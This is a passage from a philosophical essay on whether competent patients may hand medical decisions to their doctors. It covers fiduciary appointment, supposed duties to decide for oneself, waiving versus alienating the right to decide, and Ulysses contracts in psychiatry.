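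Schneider's charge, then, is mostly wrong about what leading bioethicists believed, but it is more accurate about what patients may encounter. *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy* (1996) describes an "independent choice" model at one extreme of American practice, in which doctors set out the options and the odds but withhold their recommendations. A patient with such a doctor has little alternative to deciding alone, whether or not the doctor believes patients have a duty to decide. British guidance also gives patients less freedom than the optional model might suggest. Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, report that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them that nobody else may decide for a competent adult. A doctor who follows this advice can let a patient skip most of the weighing of options, but the patient must still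 make the final decision.

Rothman also objected that he could not think of "a worse time to champion the idea of passive patients". He was writing when American managed care companies, which control costs by limiting the treatment they pay for, were gaining authority over doctors and patients. Doctors saw patients on a ten-minute schedule and had more serious financial conflicts of interest than before. Patients who gave up authority in such a system might not be giving it to a trusted physician.

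This is a good reason for doctors to keep offering choices and for patients to find out who will really decide. If an insurer will pay only for surgery, a man who tells his urologist to choose is leaving the decision to the insurer. But it isn't a reason to refuse to decide for a patient who understands the situation and trusts his doctor. Rothman himself favoured optional autonomy. He and Schneider agreed that a competent patient may decline to decide, but disagreed about whether the greater danger was doctors who press choices on people or institutions that take choices away.

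Schneider's case therefore supports only the fairly modest claim that some competent patients have understandable reasons for not wanting to decide, and that they do no wrong by acting on them unless one of the arguments for a duty to decide succeeds. He did not establish how many such patients there are, and the surveys suggest that most people who would leave the decision to a doctor still want the doctor to listen to them. He also did not explain in any detail how a patient should hand over a decision.

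### Appointing a doctor to decide

Davies and Parker propose that a competent patient should be able to appoint a doctor as his fiduciary for a medical decision, through a formal and legal transfer of authority. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to act in another person's interests. The proposal is meant for a small group of people who are able to decide but find it too much on top of being ill. Everyone else would continue to make their own decisions, with as much advice as they wanted.

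Someone first tells the patient that he can let the doctor decide, so that he doesn't need the courage to ask. He then chooses whether to do so, perhaps after discussing it with the doctor. If he lets her decide, she learns what matters to him and picks the treatment she thinks best for him, consulting him as much or as little as he likes. Her authority normally covers only that decision, and he can withdraw it at any stage. Davies and Parker call this "conditional" control, in contrast to the "active" control of a patient who makes each decision himself. The patient delegates the decision and waives his right to make it, but he does not alienate the right.

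They call the arrangement "split" decision-making to distinguish it from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the options but, on most accounts, the patient must still make the final choice. In split decision-making, the patient decides whether to appoint the doctor, who then makes that choice.

Davies and Parker would have the doctor take over a decision only at the patient's explicit request. This may seem fussy, since patients already say "you just do what you think is best", but they reply that such remarks are easy to misread. A patient who has heard two options and a recommendation might say "You choose" because he accepts the recommendation, or because he wants the doctor to decide. He may also go home mistaken about who is in charge. Some patients who seem passive are only intimidated and would like to decide if they had more support.

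One of Schneider's own examples shows the risk. A prominent doctor, Groopman, wrote in a magazine about asking a very ill patient called Maxine whether she would want life support. He told her what "most people" say, she whispered that she thought she agreed, and he recorded this as her directive. Schneider objects that Groopman was recommending a choice without telling her. Under a formal arrangement, Groopman would have had to find out whether Maxine was making the decision or leaving it to him.

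Davies and Parker suggest that a patient who appoints someone else to decide may need some minimum of information to have a real power to take the decision back, but they do not settle how much. Beauchamp and Childress give another reason for caution, which is that a patient who signs a consent form without reading it may be autonomously authorising his doctor to proceed, but he is not autonomously authorising the procedure, because he doesn't know what it involves.

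### Objections to the model

One objection is that appointing a doctor to decide cannot bring the patient the expected relief, because he chose her and could dismiss her tomorrow, so he is still responsible. Davies and Parker answer that much of the burden lies in weighing hard options while in pain or under strain, and the appointment does remove that. They add that nobody could reasonably blame a patient for following a qualified expert in good faith. The second answer is weaker, because a patient could still blame himself unreasonably for picking the wrong doctor. Murphy similarly observed that patients very commonly felt guilty about their illness, while recognizing that this guilt makes little sense.

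Scanlon's point about competence might also count against the model, since he thought that declining a choice, like being denied one, could mark a person as unfit to make it. Davies and Parker reply that a diner who can't face choosing from a menu and asks a friend to order isn't admitting that he is unfit to choose. Likewise, a patient may know that he could decide but not want to, or may think he is too emotionally close to the decision.

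Davies and Parker take the danger to vulnerable patients more seriously. There is some evidence that doctors' decisions are biased by patients' race, disability, age, gender and other characteristics. If doctors could press patients into appointing them, patients who already received worse treatment because of this bias would also lose their say over it. Davies and Parker suggest that a senior colleague, an ethics board, a friend or a relative could check the appointment before it takes effect, and that hospitals could review cases afterwards. They do not claim that these checks would remove the danger, and they allow that it might be a decisive reason not to introduce the model yet.

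Doctors might suffer too. Davies and Parker think the role adds no new kind of burden, since doctors already decide for patients who lack capacity. This seems too quick, because a competent patient, unlike an unconscious one, could have made the decision himself, and he may later ask why the doctor chose the treatment that left him incontinent. To give doctors some protection, Davies and Parker suggest that the doctor record her reasons, including what she learned of the patient's values. They also say that a patient could not sue merely because he was unhappy with the result. How well this would protect doctors depends on the law that created the role.

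It is also unclear how much authority the doctor would have. Davies and Parker, replying to a critic of doctors who take responsibility for their patients, say that the doctor's responsibility is conditional on the patient accepting her recommendations. If he has to accept each recommendation before she can act on it, he still has the final say. The model goes beyond ordinary advice only if she may go ahead unless he objects.

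### The man with prostate cancer

Under the model, when the 68-year-old tells his urologist to decide, she would first ask what he means. He might only want to know what she recommends. She can then tell him, and he can agree to it. Many patients probably want no more than that, and they don't need a fiduciary.

If he really does want the urologist to choose, she would explain that he can change his mind, and a colleague might check that he isn't just overwhelmed. It could help if the colleague gives radiotherapy, in case she overrates surgery. The urologist would then have to ask him about things the table of outcomes doesn't cover, such as how much sex matters in his marriage and whether worry about an untreated tumour would keep him awake. He would have had to answer the same questions to choose for himself, but he no longer has to turn the answers into a choice, which may be the part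 he dreads.

Suppose a patient lets someone else decide, and that person chooses surgery. The patient can use his right to take the decision back only if that person tells him the choice and leaves him time to object before the operation.

Surveillance would be harder to fit into the model because it involves a series of decisions. Any worrying test result could raise the question of whether to treat the cancer after all. If he appointed her only for the initial choice, he would then have to make the decision he wanted to avoid. If he appointed her for all of them, the arrangement could last for years, with much more at stake than one treatment. Davies and Parker defend handing over particular decisions, but say that one might well worry about a competent person who handed over most of the important ones. A man who left every decision about his cancer to his urologist would still make the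 other decisions in his life, but he would have handed over far more than the single decision their model normally covers.

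## The view that people have a duty to decide for themselves

A patient who leaves a decision to his doctor does wrong if he had a duty to make it himself. Rothman knew of nobody who defended such a duty outright, and the writers who come closest mostly don't go that far. Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher, wrote about the state, and Kant and his followers wrote about what people owe themselves. The ethicist Robert Veatch and the psychoanalyst Jay Katz wrote about patients, but mainly to change how doctors behave.

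"A duty to decide" can also mean several things. The most demanding is a duty to judge the options for oneself and pick one. A patient might instead have only a duty to hear the options, or to explain his priorities to whoever decides. He might also have a duty to remain answerable, accepting afterwards that he chose to hand over the decision. The 68-year-old with prostate cancer could meet all of these weaker duties and still let his urologist choose.

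### Taking responsibility

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, Wolff (1970) assumes that people are responsible for their actions because they can choose how to act. He thinks that *taking* responsibility also requires trying to work out what one ought to do, by gaining knowledge, reflecting on one's motives and predicting what will happen. In his view, everyone who has free will and reason has a continuing obligation to do this, and so to make the final decision about what to do.

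Wolff allows people to take advice, as long as they decide for themselves whether it is good. On moral questions, he thinks they should learn from others the way a mathematician learns from colleagues, by seeing that an argument is valid, rather than the way people learn from an explorer, by believing reports about places they cannot see. A person who accepts someone else's word as final forfeits his autonomy but is still responsible for what he does on that person's instructions.

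Wolff's objection to delegation also applies to some deference. In his view, a man who accepts the urologist's recommendation without considering whether it is good forfeits his autonomy, just as he would if he told her to choose.

Yet Wolff gives the example of a patient who forfeits his autonomy by putting himself in his doctor's hands, and concedes that this can be reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable *not* to give up one's autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that autonomy is "the primary obligation of man". If a patient may set the obligation aside for the sake of expertise, Wolff needs to explain why a citizen may not do the same.

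The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes *moral* autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law instead of merely heeding what others say, from *personal* autonomy, the capacity to decide on a course of action in one's own life. Wolff's argument is most convincing about moral questions. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has to ask whether that would be wrong, and he can't avoid the question by saying that he chose a regiment with good officers. But surgery, radiotherapy and surveillance are all morally acceptable for the man of 68, and he will bear most of the consequences. If his wife depended on him for her care, he would also face a moral question, which he could not leave to a urologist.

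He can also take responsibility for choosing who decides. He can find out how many men like him the urologist has treated and whether she leans towards surgery because she performs it. He can ask himself whether he trusts her or is only frightened. Wolff might answer that this makes him responsible for appointing her, but he is still only following instructions when he turns up for the operation.

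That description fits a man who would go along with anything, but not one who keeps listening and would object if his urologist's choice seemed plainly wrong for him. Wolff himself says that a passenger on a sinking ship who does what the captain says because disobedience would cause harmful confusion is not really obeying. The passenger has his own reason for going along, and so does a patient who thinks that his urologist, once she knows what he cares about, will choose better than he would. In such a case, choosing a delegate carefully does seem enough to meet the responsibility Wolff describes, although the patient must still answer for having chosen her.

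### Duties to oneself

Kant thought people have duties to themselves, including a duty not to be servile by subjecting their will to another person's. A Kantian argument for a duty to decide might run as follows. A person's capacity to reason and set his own aims has worth whether or not he cares about it, so he has to respect it in himself as well as in others. He fails to respect it when he subjects his will to someone else's. If he lets a doctor decide what happens to his body, he subjects his will to hers, so he must decide for himself even if he would rather not.

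Duties to oneself raise a well-known puzzle. If a friend owes a man money, the man can release him from the debt. If the man owed something to himself, he would be both debtor and creditor and could release himself whenever he liked, so the duty would hardly bind him. On this reasoning, a patient who says "you decide" would release himself from any duty to decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes several ways around the puzzle. Some philosophers say that these duties concern oneself but are owed to others. Aristotle thought that suicide was an injustice to the state and not to oneself, and a surgeon who does hand exercises may be doing them for her patients' sake. This doesn't help to show that the man must decide for himself, because if he owes his wife and daughter a good decision, he should leave it to whoever will decide best.

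Another answer is that people simply have such duties, without owing them to anyone. Nobody could then release a person from them, but a Kantian would still have to show that making one's medical decisions oneself is such a duty.

Another possibility is that he owes the duty to himself but cannot release himself from it. If nobody can sell himself into slavery, then a person cannot release other people from their duty not to enslave him. He might likewise be unable to release himself from some duties.

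So people may well have duties to themselves that they can't release themselves from, but it is harder to show that leaving a decision to a doctor breaches one. Kant's examples of servility include selling oneself into slavery and running up crushing debts, which can leave a person unable to pursue his own aims for years. The man of 68 can take his decision back until the treatment starts, and he may pursue his aims better if he isn't busy comparing rates of incontinence. Kant's duty gives him a reason not to permanently give up his right to decide, and it may also count against a lifelong habit of submission, which the philosopher Thomas Hill discussed as servility, but it doesn't obviously stop him from waiving the right once.

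A Kantian could appeal instead to the duty to develop one's talents, and cite John Stuart Mill's view that people strengthen their judgement by making choices. But this is a reason to make many decisions over a lifetime, which a man of 68 has presumably already done.

### What doctors cannot know

In *Patient, Heal Thyself*, Veatch argues that the right treatment is the one that best serves a patient's good as a whole, of which health is only a part. Which treatment does so depends on the patient's own beliefs and values, and a doctor cannot be an authority on those. Veatch concludes that it makes no sense for doctors to prescribe or even recommend a treatment.

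The surgeon Sherwin Nuland describes some of Veatch's cases in *Autonomy Amuck*, a hostile review in The New Republic. In one, a man refuses a kidney from his identical twin because he fears unlikely complications for his brother. In another, a 58-year-old man turns down an expensive experimental operation, which his insurer would pay for, because he thinks the money could do more good elsewhere. Medical training would not help a doctor predict either refusal. Veatch extends the argument to small choices, such as whether to take a drug as a pill or a liquid and which manufacturer to buy it from. He would also abolish the need for prescriptions. A doctor or another qualified person would certify the diagnosis and the patient's competence, and the patient would then choose and buy a drug.

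Strictly speaking, this limits what doctors may do and places no duty on patients. In practice, it would affect the man of 68 much as a duty would, because his urologist would have to refuse when he asked her to decide. He could only turn to someone who knows his values, such as his wife. Rothman read Veatch as more interested in dialogue than in imposing unwanted autonomy on patients, but he was writing before this book came out, and a doctor who may not recommend anything can contribute little to a dialogue.

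But the urologist can ask him. Doctors may often fail to ask, as Braddock and colleagues found, but that is a reason to make them ask rather than to make patients choose.

Veatch could answer that no patient can list everything that might matter to him, and that a doctor will weigh his answers with her own values in mind. Katz raised a similar worry in his encyclopedia article on informed consent. He wrote that choosing a breast cancer treatment involves emotional, aesthetic and religious judgements as well as medical ones, and that doctors have preferences their patients may not share. A urologist who asks good questions could still choose badly, but so could the patient, who has to guess what living with incontinence would be like. Which of them is more likely to go wrong varies from case to case, so Veatch's argument can't support a general rule that the patient must choose.

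His argument also seems inconsistent when a patient doesn't want to choose. If the patient's values should determine everything down to the form of a pill, they should also determine who makes the decision. The man of 68 may care more about being spared the choice than about getting a treatment that fits his values perfectly. Nuland says that every physician can tell stories about patients who insisted that the doctor choose. A doctor who refuses such a patient because only the patient's values count is overriding one of those values.

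### Katz's duty to talk

Katz also wanted doctors to stop routinely making decisions for patients, but he thought the remedy was conversation. In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), he distinguished the right to decide without interference from what he called *psychological autonomy*, the capacity to reflect on a choice and make it. Illness can weaken this capacity even when the patient keeps the full right to decide.

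Hashimoto and Haddad (1988), in *Professor Katz's Study of Human Relationships*, explain how this led Katz to distrust a patient who says "you decide". He thought that illness could make people regress to childhood and pin unrealistic hopes and fears on the doctor, and that their willingness to hand over all authority might reflect only this. But he believed they could still respond to illness as adults if doctors helped them. He therefore thought that a doctor should refuse, at least at first, to take sole responsibility for the decision.

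Katz suspected that doctors cause some of this passivity. In his encyclopedia article he argues that doctors make patients less competent than they would otherwise be by keeping them uninformed, and that this reduced competence then seems to justify not informing them. But he admits that researchers knew very little about how much doctors contribute to regression, or how much they could prevent it by inviting patients to take part.

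Capron's 1987 *Introduction to "The Silent World of Doctor and Patient"* describes Katz's model, in which the patient has the final say about treatment but both doctor and patient have an obligation to reflect and to explore their expectations, fears and uncertainties together. Katz acknowledged that insisting on this with an unwilling patient was somewhat paternalistic, even coercive. He defended it by arguing that patients need such conversations to exercise their right to decide in any meaningful way, and that without them doctors may accidentally impose their own values.

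Kohn (2005) notes that Katz accepts in the book that patients can autonomously ask their doctors to decide for them, although he thinks a doctor should first challenge the request vigorously. If the man of 68 hears the urologist out and still wants her to choose, Katz would let her do so rather than require him to decide. This is close to what Davies and Parker propose.

Kohn makes the point to defend Katz against an essay by Atul Gawande. Gawande, then a surgical resident, thought that patients often don't want the freedom doctors have given them. His daughter was born prematurely and went into intensive care at eleven days old, and he was glad to leave the decisions to her doctors, who could live with the consequences. He didn't lack medical knowledge, and discussing the options would not have removed his reason for leaving the decisions to them. But he was deciding for his child, so the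 example doesn't show what he would have wanted for himself.

Capron reports several objections to Katz. The ethicist Arthur Caplan pointed out that many patients are reluctant to take part in these conversations, and that doctors who force them to are in charge again. The law professor Charles Baron feared a new "psychiatric paternalism". Katz would disregard a refusal of treatment if the consequences were grave and the patient's thinking was seriously impaired, and he apparently regarded unwillingness to give any reasons as the clearest case of such impairment. A patient who wanted to be left alone could lose his right to refuse by keeping quiet. Thomas Duffy, a professor of medicine at Yale, doubted that ordinary doctors could learn as much about a patient's inner life as a psychoanalyst does over years.

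Baron's objection is a good reason not to treat silence as incapacity, but a doctor can ask a patient to talk without threatening to overrule him if he won't. Caplan's objection is harder to answer, because for someone like Reynolds Price, who never opened his medical file, a compulsory discussion of the options would be exactly what he was trying to avoid. The best reason to challenge such a patient is that his doctor can't otherwise tell a settled wish from panic or a misunderstanding. Once he has calmly repeated the request, she has much less reason to keep pressing. Katz's psychology also applies to patients who keep decisions for themselves, since someone who insists on controlling every detail of his treatment may be acting on fears he doesn't recognise.

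### What the man of 68 has left undone

When the man tells his urologist "you decide", he has met some of the possible duties and not others.

| Duty | Has he met it? |
|---|---|
| To make the decision | No, if he wants her to pick the treatment. If he only wants a recommendation, he can still meet it by judging her advice before he accepts it. |
| To hear the options | Yes. He has read the table of outcomes and asked about it. |
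| To state his values | Not yet. He breaks this duty if she asks what matters to him and he won't say. |
| To remain answerable | Yes, so far. He would break it by later claiming that he had no part in how the treatment was chosen. |

The weaker duties don't depend on any theory of autonomy. A patient who asks someone else to decide for him is giving her a difficult job, and it is only fair to give her what she needs to do it well. He doesn't need to hear every statistic, but he should know roughly what he is leaving to her so that he can tell whether she is the right person to ask. He can fairly complain if she is careless or ignores what he told her. But if she weighs the risks as he would have wanted and he still ends up incontinent, he can regret the result but can't fairly say that she forced it on him.

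Stating his values is the duty a patient is most likely to break by accident when he asks someone else to decide. If he is frightened, he may say "you decide" just to end the conversation, then shrug when asked what matters to him. The person deciding would then have to guess, and might well choose the treatment they would want for themselves.

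## The view that a decision can be handed over but the right to decide cannot

A patient who explains what matters to him and accepts that he chose to delegate can let a doctor choose his treatment without doing anything wrong. That leaves open how much he may hand over, and for how long. The man of 68 with prostate cancer might let his urologist make:

- one decision, between surveillance, surgery and radiotherapy
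- every decision during one hospital stay
- every medical decision for the rest of his life, with a right to take them back whenever he likes
- every medical decision for the rest of his life, with no right to take them back

On one influential view, a person may hand over as many decisions as they like, but not the right to make them. This rules out only arrangements they can't take back.

### What a right is made of

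In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. The man's right to decide about surgery contains all four of the main ones:

- A *claim* is the other side of someone else's duty. He has a claim that the urologist not operate without his agreement, because she has a duty not to.
- A *liberty* is the absence of a duty. He has no duty to have surgery and no duty to refuse it.
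- A *power* is the ability to change people's claims and duties. When he agrees to surgery, he ends the urologist's duty not to operate.
- An *immunity* is protection against other people's powers. His daughter can't end the urologist's duty by signing the form for him, and neither can the hospital.

When a patient tells his urologist to choose his treatment, he uses his power to release her from the duty to get his agreement to the particular treatment, and he gives her the power to choose it. He keeps the power to reinstate that duty, so his right to decide survives the waiver.

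If he alienated the right, he would lose the power to bring the duty back. To alienate it, then, he would need a further power to give up his power to change his mind. People who call the right inalienable think he doesn't have that further power.

An inalienable right therefore limits the person who has it. McConnell (2000), who defends inalienable rights in medicine and law, including a right of informed consent, accepts this. He argues that other rights restrain other people, but an inalienable right seems to limit its holder, because even the holder's consent doesn't justify others in encroaching on it. Hohfeld's scheme describes this limit but doesn't justify it.

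### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The best-known justification comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may interfere with an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others. In chapter 5 he defends the rule that courts should not enforce a contract of slavery, even though a man who sells himself may harm nobody else.

Mill argues that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. A person's choice is evidence that what he chose is desirable to him, or at least bearable, and he will usually do best if others let him pursue his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of himself. That he remains a slave is no evidence that he can bear it, since he isn't free to leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't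 require that someone should be "free not to be free".

The passage is less than a page long but contains several arguments, and Archard (1990) devoted a whole article, *Freedom Not to be Free*, to it.

Freely giving up one's freedom is not a contradiction, although Mill's conclusion makes it sound like one. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for people to bring his food and take away his rubbish at nine each morning. If he decides at ten o'clock that he wants to leave, he must wait 23 hours. He has freely given up his freedom for a while, and the story is coherent. A longer confinement would be worse for him, but no more contradictory.

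Mill might instead be comparing amounts of freedom. The slavery contract uses one free choice to remove all later ones, so a man has more freedom over his whole life if no court will enforce it. This explains why slavery differs from a single operation. But it would also justify stopping people from doing dangerous things that Mill would have allowed, since a climber who falls to his death also loses all his future freedom. It also assumes that freedom matters in itself. Sneddon (2001) argues in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* that this assumption led Mill and later writers such as Gerald Dworkin to misunderstand the problem with slavery, and that freedom is a means rather than a central value in itself. If he is right, how serious it is to lose some freedom depends on what the person needed it for, and a man who never again chooses his own drugs loses far less than a slave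 does.

A different worry is that nobody would agree to such a contract voluntarily. Feinberg reads the American revolutionary Samuel Adams as implying that only "fear, fraud, or mistake" could lead someone to renounce a natural right. Feinberg himself suggests only that the state may never have good enough evidence of a fully voluntary choice to outweigh the presumption that no sane, fully informed person would sell himself into slavery.

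This presumption is much weaker in medicine. Reynolds Price had an understandable reason for never opening his medical file, and a patient who never wanted to make another medical decision might have one too. A judge could interview that patient several times over a year and find no fear, fraud or mistake. If the only objection to the contract were doubt that he meant it, the judge would have to enforce it.

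Mill's remark about evidence is more convincing. A patient's silence is some sign that he can live with the arrangement only if he is free to dismiss his doctor. If he protests, a court that held him to the contract would be acting on what he thought was good for him years ago rather than what he thinks now. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, raises a similar difficulty about promises and contracts in general. People keep revising their values and plans, so a long commitment serves the older ones at the expense of the newer. She regards this fickleness as a valuable feature of people whose moral faculties are active, not a mere weakness.

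Mill concluded that, outside money matters, people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract. His argument supports this as long as a person's later judgement is at least as good a guide as their earlier one, which is usually but not always true.

### Nozick's free system

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. It would also allow him to commit himself permanently never to do so. In Hohfeld's terms, Nozick thought people have the power to destroy their own powers. On his view, someone may do anything to himself, or let another person do it, unless he has taken on an obligation to a third party not to.

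According to Ellerman (2024), Locke, Montesquieu and Blackstone all accepted some voluntary form of slavery before Nozick did. But Locke's example was a man who had committed a capital crime and whose captor put him to work instead of killing him. Locke says this man had *forfeited* his life, and Feinberg distinguishes forfeiting a right, which means losing it through one's own wrongdoing, from giving it away. A patient who is tired of making decisions hasn't forfeited the right to make them, so Locke's example doesn't apply.

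Ellerman (2025), in *Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, argues against Nozick that any practice that in effect treats a person as a non-person, only as a means, violates that person's inalienable rights even with consent. He also discusses a paper by "J. Philmore", which follows Nozick in arguing that selling oneself and renting oneself out to an employer are morally equivalent. But an employee keeps the right to resign, which someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up.

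Ellerman's answer is more convincing about slaves than about patients. A master can use a slave for any purpose, whereas a urologist with permanent authority over a man's treatment could still have a duty to act for his good. Although she could ignore his objections, which is bad enough, she could not use him for whatever purpose she liked.

A better reply to Nozick is that the patient loses very little if the contract is unenforceable. He can still do whatever his urologist says for the rest of his life, by choosing to at each appointment. He just can't give her authority that lasts after he stops wanting her to have it. Being able to do that is sometimes valuable, as with Feinberg's imaginary slave, who gets a million dollars for a favourite cause. Nobody would pay that much for a servant who could leave the next day. A patient has much less to gain from binding himself, unless he expects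 to change his mind for the worse.

### Feinberg on waiving and relinquishing

Writing about euthanasia, Feinberg separates two ideas that people tend to confuse when they call a right inalienable. The American Declaration of Independence calls the right to life "unalienable", and he wants to block the inference that nobody can validly ask to die.

A *discretionary* right is one that its holder can choose whether to use. The right to travel to Boston, for example, is also a right to stay at home. A *mandatory* right can be used in only one way, so it is also a duty. Feinberg's main example is a child's right to education. Other people must provide a school and not keep her out of it, but she has no right to stay away. Jury service is similar. Someone who has been summoned will probably call it a duty, while someone whom the law excludes from juries will call it a right.

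The belief that patients have a duty to decide treats their right to decide as mandatory. Feinberg finds the idea of mandatory rights paternalistic, though not always sinister. He says it is reasonable enough for children but demeaning when applied to adults who can run their own lives.

Feinberg also distinguishes *waiving* a right from *relinquishing*, or alienating, it. A right can therefore be both discretionary and inalienable. Its holder may give up what it protects, but must keep the discretion to decide about it. Feinberg thinks this is probably what the American founders meant. A dying person who asks a friend to kill him gives up his life but not his right to life, because "to waive the right is to exercise that discretion."

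Feinberg calls this position coherent and reasonably plausible, but he doesn't fully commit to it and admits to doubts about inalienable rights in general. He also describes an "extreme antipaternalist", who thinks people can relinquish any right if their choice is informed, well considered and uncoerced, and he warns against dismissing this view too quickly. His later writing seems to lean towards the antipaternalist's view. In a passage quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he describes respect for autonomy as respect for a person's "unfettered voluntary choice", limited only by the interests of others.

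Another of Feinberg's examples blurs the line between waiving a right and relinquishing it. He imagines a community with an annual spring rite in which volunteers hunt and kill one another in a forest for an hour. Each has waived his right to life, and nobody can change his mind until the hour is up. Feinberg calls this a stronger sense of "waiving", which is really short-term renunciation, and says it differs from slavery only in degree. In the weaker, more ordinary sense, a person who waives a right can take it back at any time, as with a living will.

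If waiving a right and alienating it differ only in degree, a long enough waiver amounts to alienation. Suppose the man of 68 gives his urologist all his medical decisions for 30 years, with no way to revoke this. On paper he has only waived his right, since he gets it back at 98, but he will probably be dead by then. He is protected by being able to change his mind when he might need to, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

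Feinberg would let the state ban the spring rite even if people have the right to risk their own lives, partly because the volunteers may not be choosing freely when those who stay out face disgrace. The same concern would apply to a patient whose family or hospital expected him to sign over his decisions, and it would matter more the longer he signed them over for.

### Kuflik on keeping watch

While Feinberg's distinctions concern what a person is able to do with his right, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik considered what a reasonable person would do with it. In a 1984 article, *The Inalienability of Autonomy*, he argued that someone can have good reason to follow another person's judgement but may not promise never to reconsider. In *Computers in control* (1999), he argued that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, "human or cybernetic", but not give up what he calls background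 oversight. They must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is doing what they authorised, and to take the authority back if not.

Kuflik asks less of people than Wolff, who thought they should judge for themselves whether each piece of advice is good. The man of 68 has to notice whether his urologist still asks what he wants, whether she has started rushing him, and whether her predictions about his recovery came true, but he doesn't have to work out whether radiotherapy would suit him better than surgery. He can judge his urologist in this way without medical training, just as he can tell a good plumber from a bad one without being able to fix a sink.

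The case for oversight is that his reasons for trusting her could stop being true. He chose her because she was skilled, knew him well and had no stake in the outcome. She might retire and pass him to a colleague, or join a clinic that pays her for each operation. If he has promised never to reconsider, he has promised to keep following her even if those reasons no longer hold. That is a strange promise for a reasonable person to make, even one who was right to trust her at the start.

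Someone who panics easily could object that his own oversight is unreliable, since he might dismiss a good doctor over a bad night's sleep. That risk doesn't justify giving up oversight altogether, because he can review the arrangement at calm moments or with a friend present.

Kuflik also thinks that some things, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving one's daily crossword, should not be left to anyone else, even someone more reliable. He concludes that other people, or machines, can appropriately live only so much of a person's life for him. This would allow the man to delegate a choice of treatment, but it suggests a limit on how many decisions he should delegate, even if he can take them all back.

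### The four hand-overs compared

None of these writers discusses the man's four options, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for those options. The Feinberg column gives the position he attributes to the American founders.

| What he hands over | Mill | Feinberg | Kuflik | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treatment decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he is ready to step in | Yes |
| All decisions in one hospital stay | Yes, if he has some freedom to withdraw | Yes, perhaps even if he can't withdraw until he goes home | Yes, if he keeps watch | Yes |
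| All medical decisions for life, revocable | Yes | Yes | Only if he reviews the arrangement from time to time | Yes |
| All medical decisions for life, irrevocable | No | No | No | Yes |

Defenders of this view all allow a person to hand over a single decision. Mill wrote that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, though not to give it up.

The hospital stay is a harder case because so much can happen in a week. Suppose the man has surgery, develops an infection, and needs a second operation that he hadn't thought about when he told the urologist to decide everything. If he can withdraw, he can stop and ask about it. If he can't, the arrangement still counts as waiving in Feinberg's strong sense, since he gets his right back when he goes home. But by then it is too late to refuse the second operation, which may have done permanent damage. Mill's demand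 for some freedom to withdraw is the safer rule, and a patient who is content with his doctor loses nothing by it.

If the arrangement is lifelong but revocable, Feinberg would ask whether the man can still change his mind, and Kuflik would ask whether he would ever know when to do so. He might sign at 68, stop reading letters from the hospital, and by 78 have no idea what drugs he takes or why. He can still revoke the arrangement, but he can't tell whether he should. Kuflik's requirement addresses this problem, and a short yearly conversation about what the urologist has decided, and whether he wants her to carry on, would probably satisfy it.

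Dementia creates a worse problem. If the man loses the capacity to decide, he also loses the ability to revoke the arrangement, so it becomes irrevocable even though its terms haven't changed. This doesn't make it wrong to sign the arrangement, because somebody will have to decide for him then anyway. But it gives him a good reason to name a second person who can dismiss the urologist on his behalf.

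Only Nozick would let the man bind himself for life. The contract would be much milder than slavery, since he could still choose where to live, whom to see and how to spend his money. Anyone who objects only to the loss of future freedom might therefore accept it. Mill's point about evidence still counts against it, because the contract would make a difference only when the man disagreed with his urologist and wanted to stop her, which is when he most needs the power to do so.

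### Ulysses contracts

Some people expect to change their minds for the worse and want someone to stop them. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

In psychiatry, a *Ulysses contract* is an arrangement in which a patient, while well, asks others to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she objects then. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had several manic episodes. Each began with a week of little sleep and great confidence, and during the last one she gave away her savings and lost her job. While well, she writes that if she goes three nights without sleep and starts spending heavily, her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital and give her the drug that worked before, whatever she says.

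In Hohfeld's terms, she waives her claim against unwanted treatment and also gives up her power to take the waiver back during the episode. So this is waiving in Feinberg's stronger sense, like the spring rite, except that its purpose is to protect her.

Often she will have lost the capacity to decide by the time her psychiatrist acts, and the contract is then fairly easy to defend. Someone has to decide for her, and her own instructions, drawn from experience of the same illness, are a better guide than a stranger's opinion of what is good for her. She has not handed over a decision that she could have made competently that day.

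The case is harder earlier in the episode. She has slept badly for three nights and bought a car, but she can still explain what the drug does, what happened last time and why she doesn't want it now. She is competent, at least by the usual tests, and she refuses. Her savings may be gone if the psychiatrist waits until she is plainly incompetent, but treating her now means overriding a competent woman's refusal because of a form.

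Mill's point about evidence, which was an argument against lifelong contracts, can support this one. Her choices are normally the best evidence of what is good for her, but she has learned from several episodes that her choices in the first week of mania are bad evidence. After each episode, she was sorry that nobody had stopped her. A patient who signs away all his medical decisions for life has no comparable reason to think his later objections will be mistaken.

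Bagchi's point supports the opposite conclusion, because the woman may really have changed her mind between signing the form and falling ill. She may have decided that the drug's side effects are worse than the mania, or that she would rather risk her savings than spend another month in hospital. If she first says this on the third sleepless night, her psychiatrist can't easily tell whether it is a revised judgement or a symptom. But it would be unfair to treat every objection as a symptom, since she could then never object successfully to anything.

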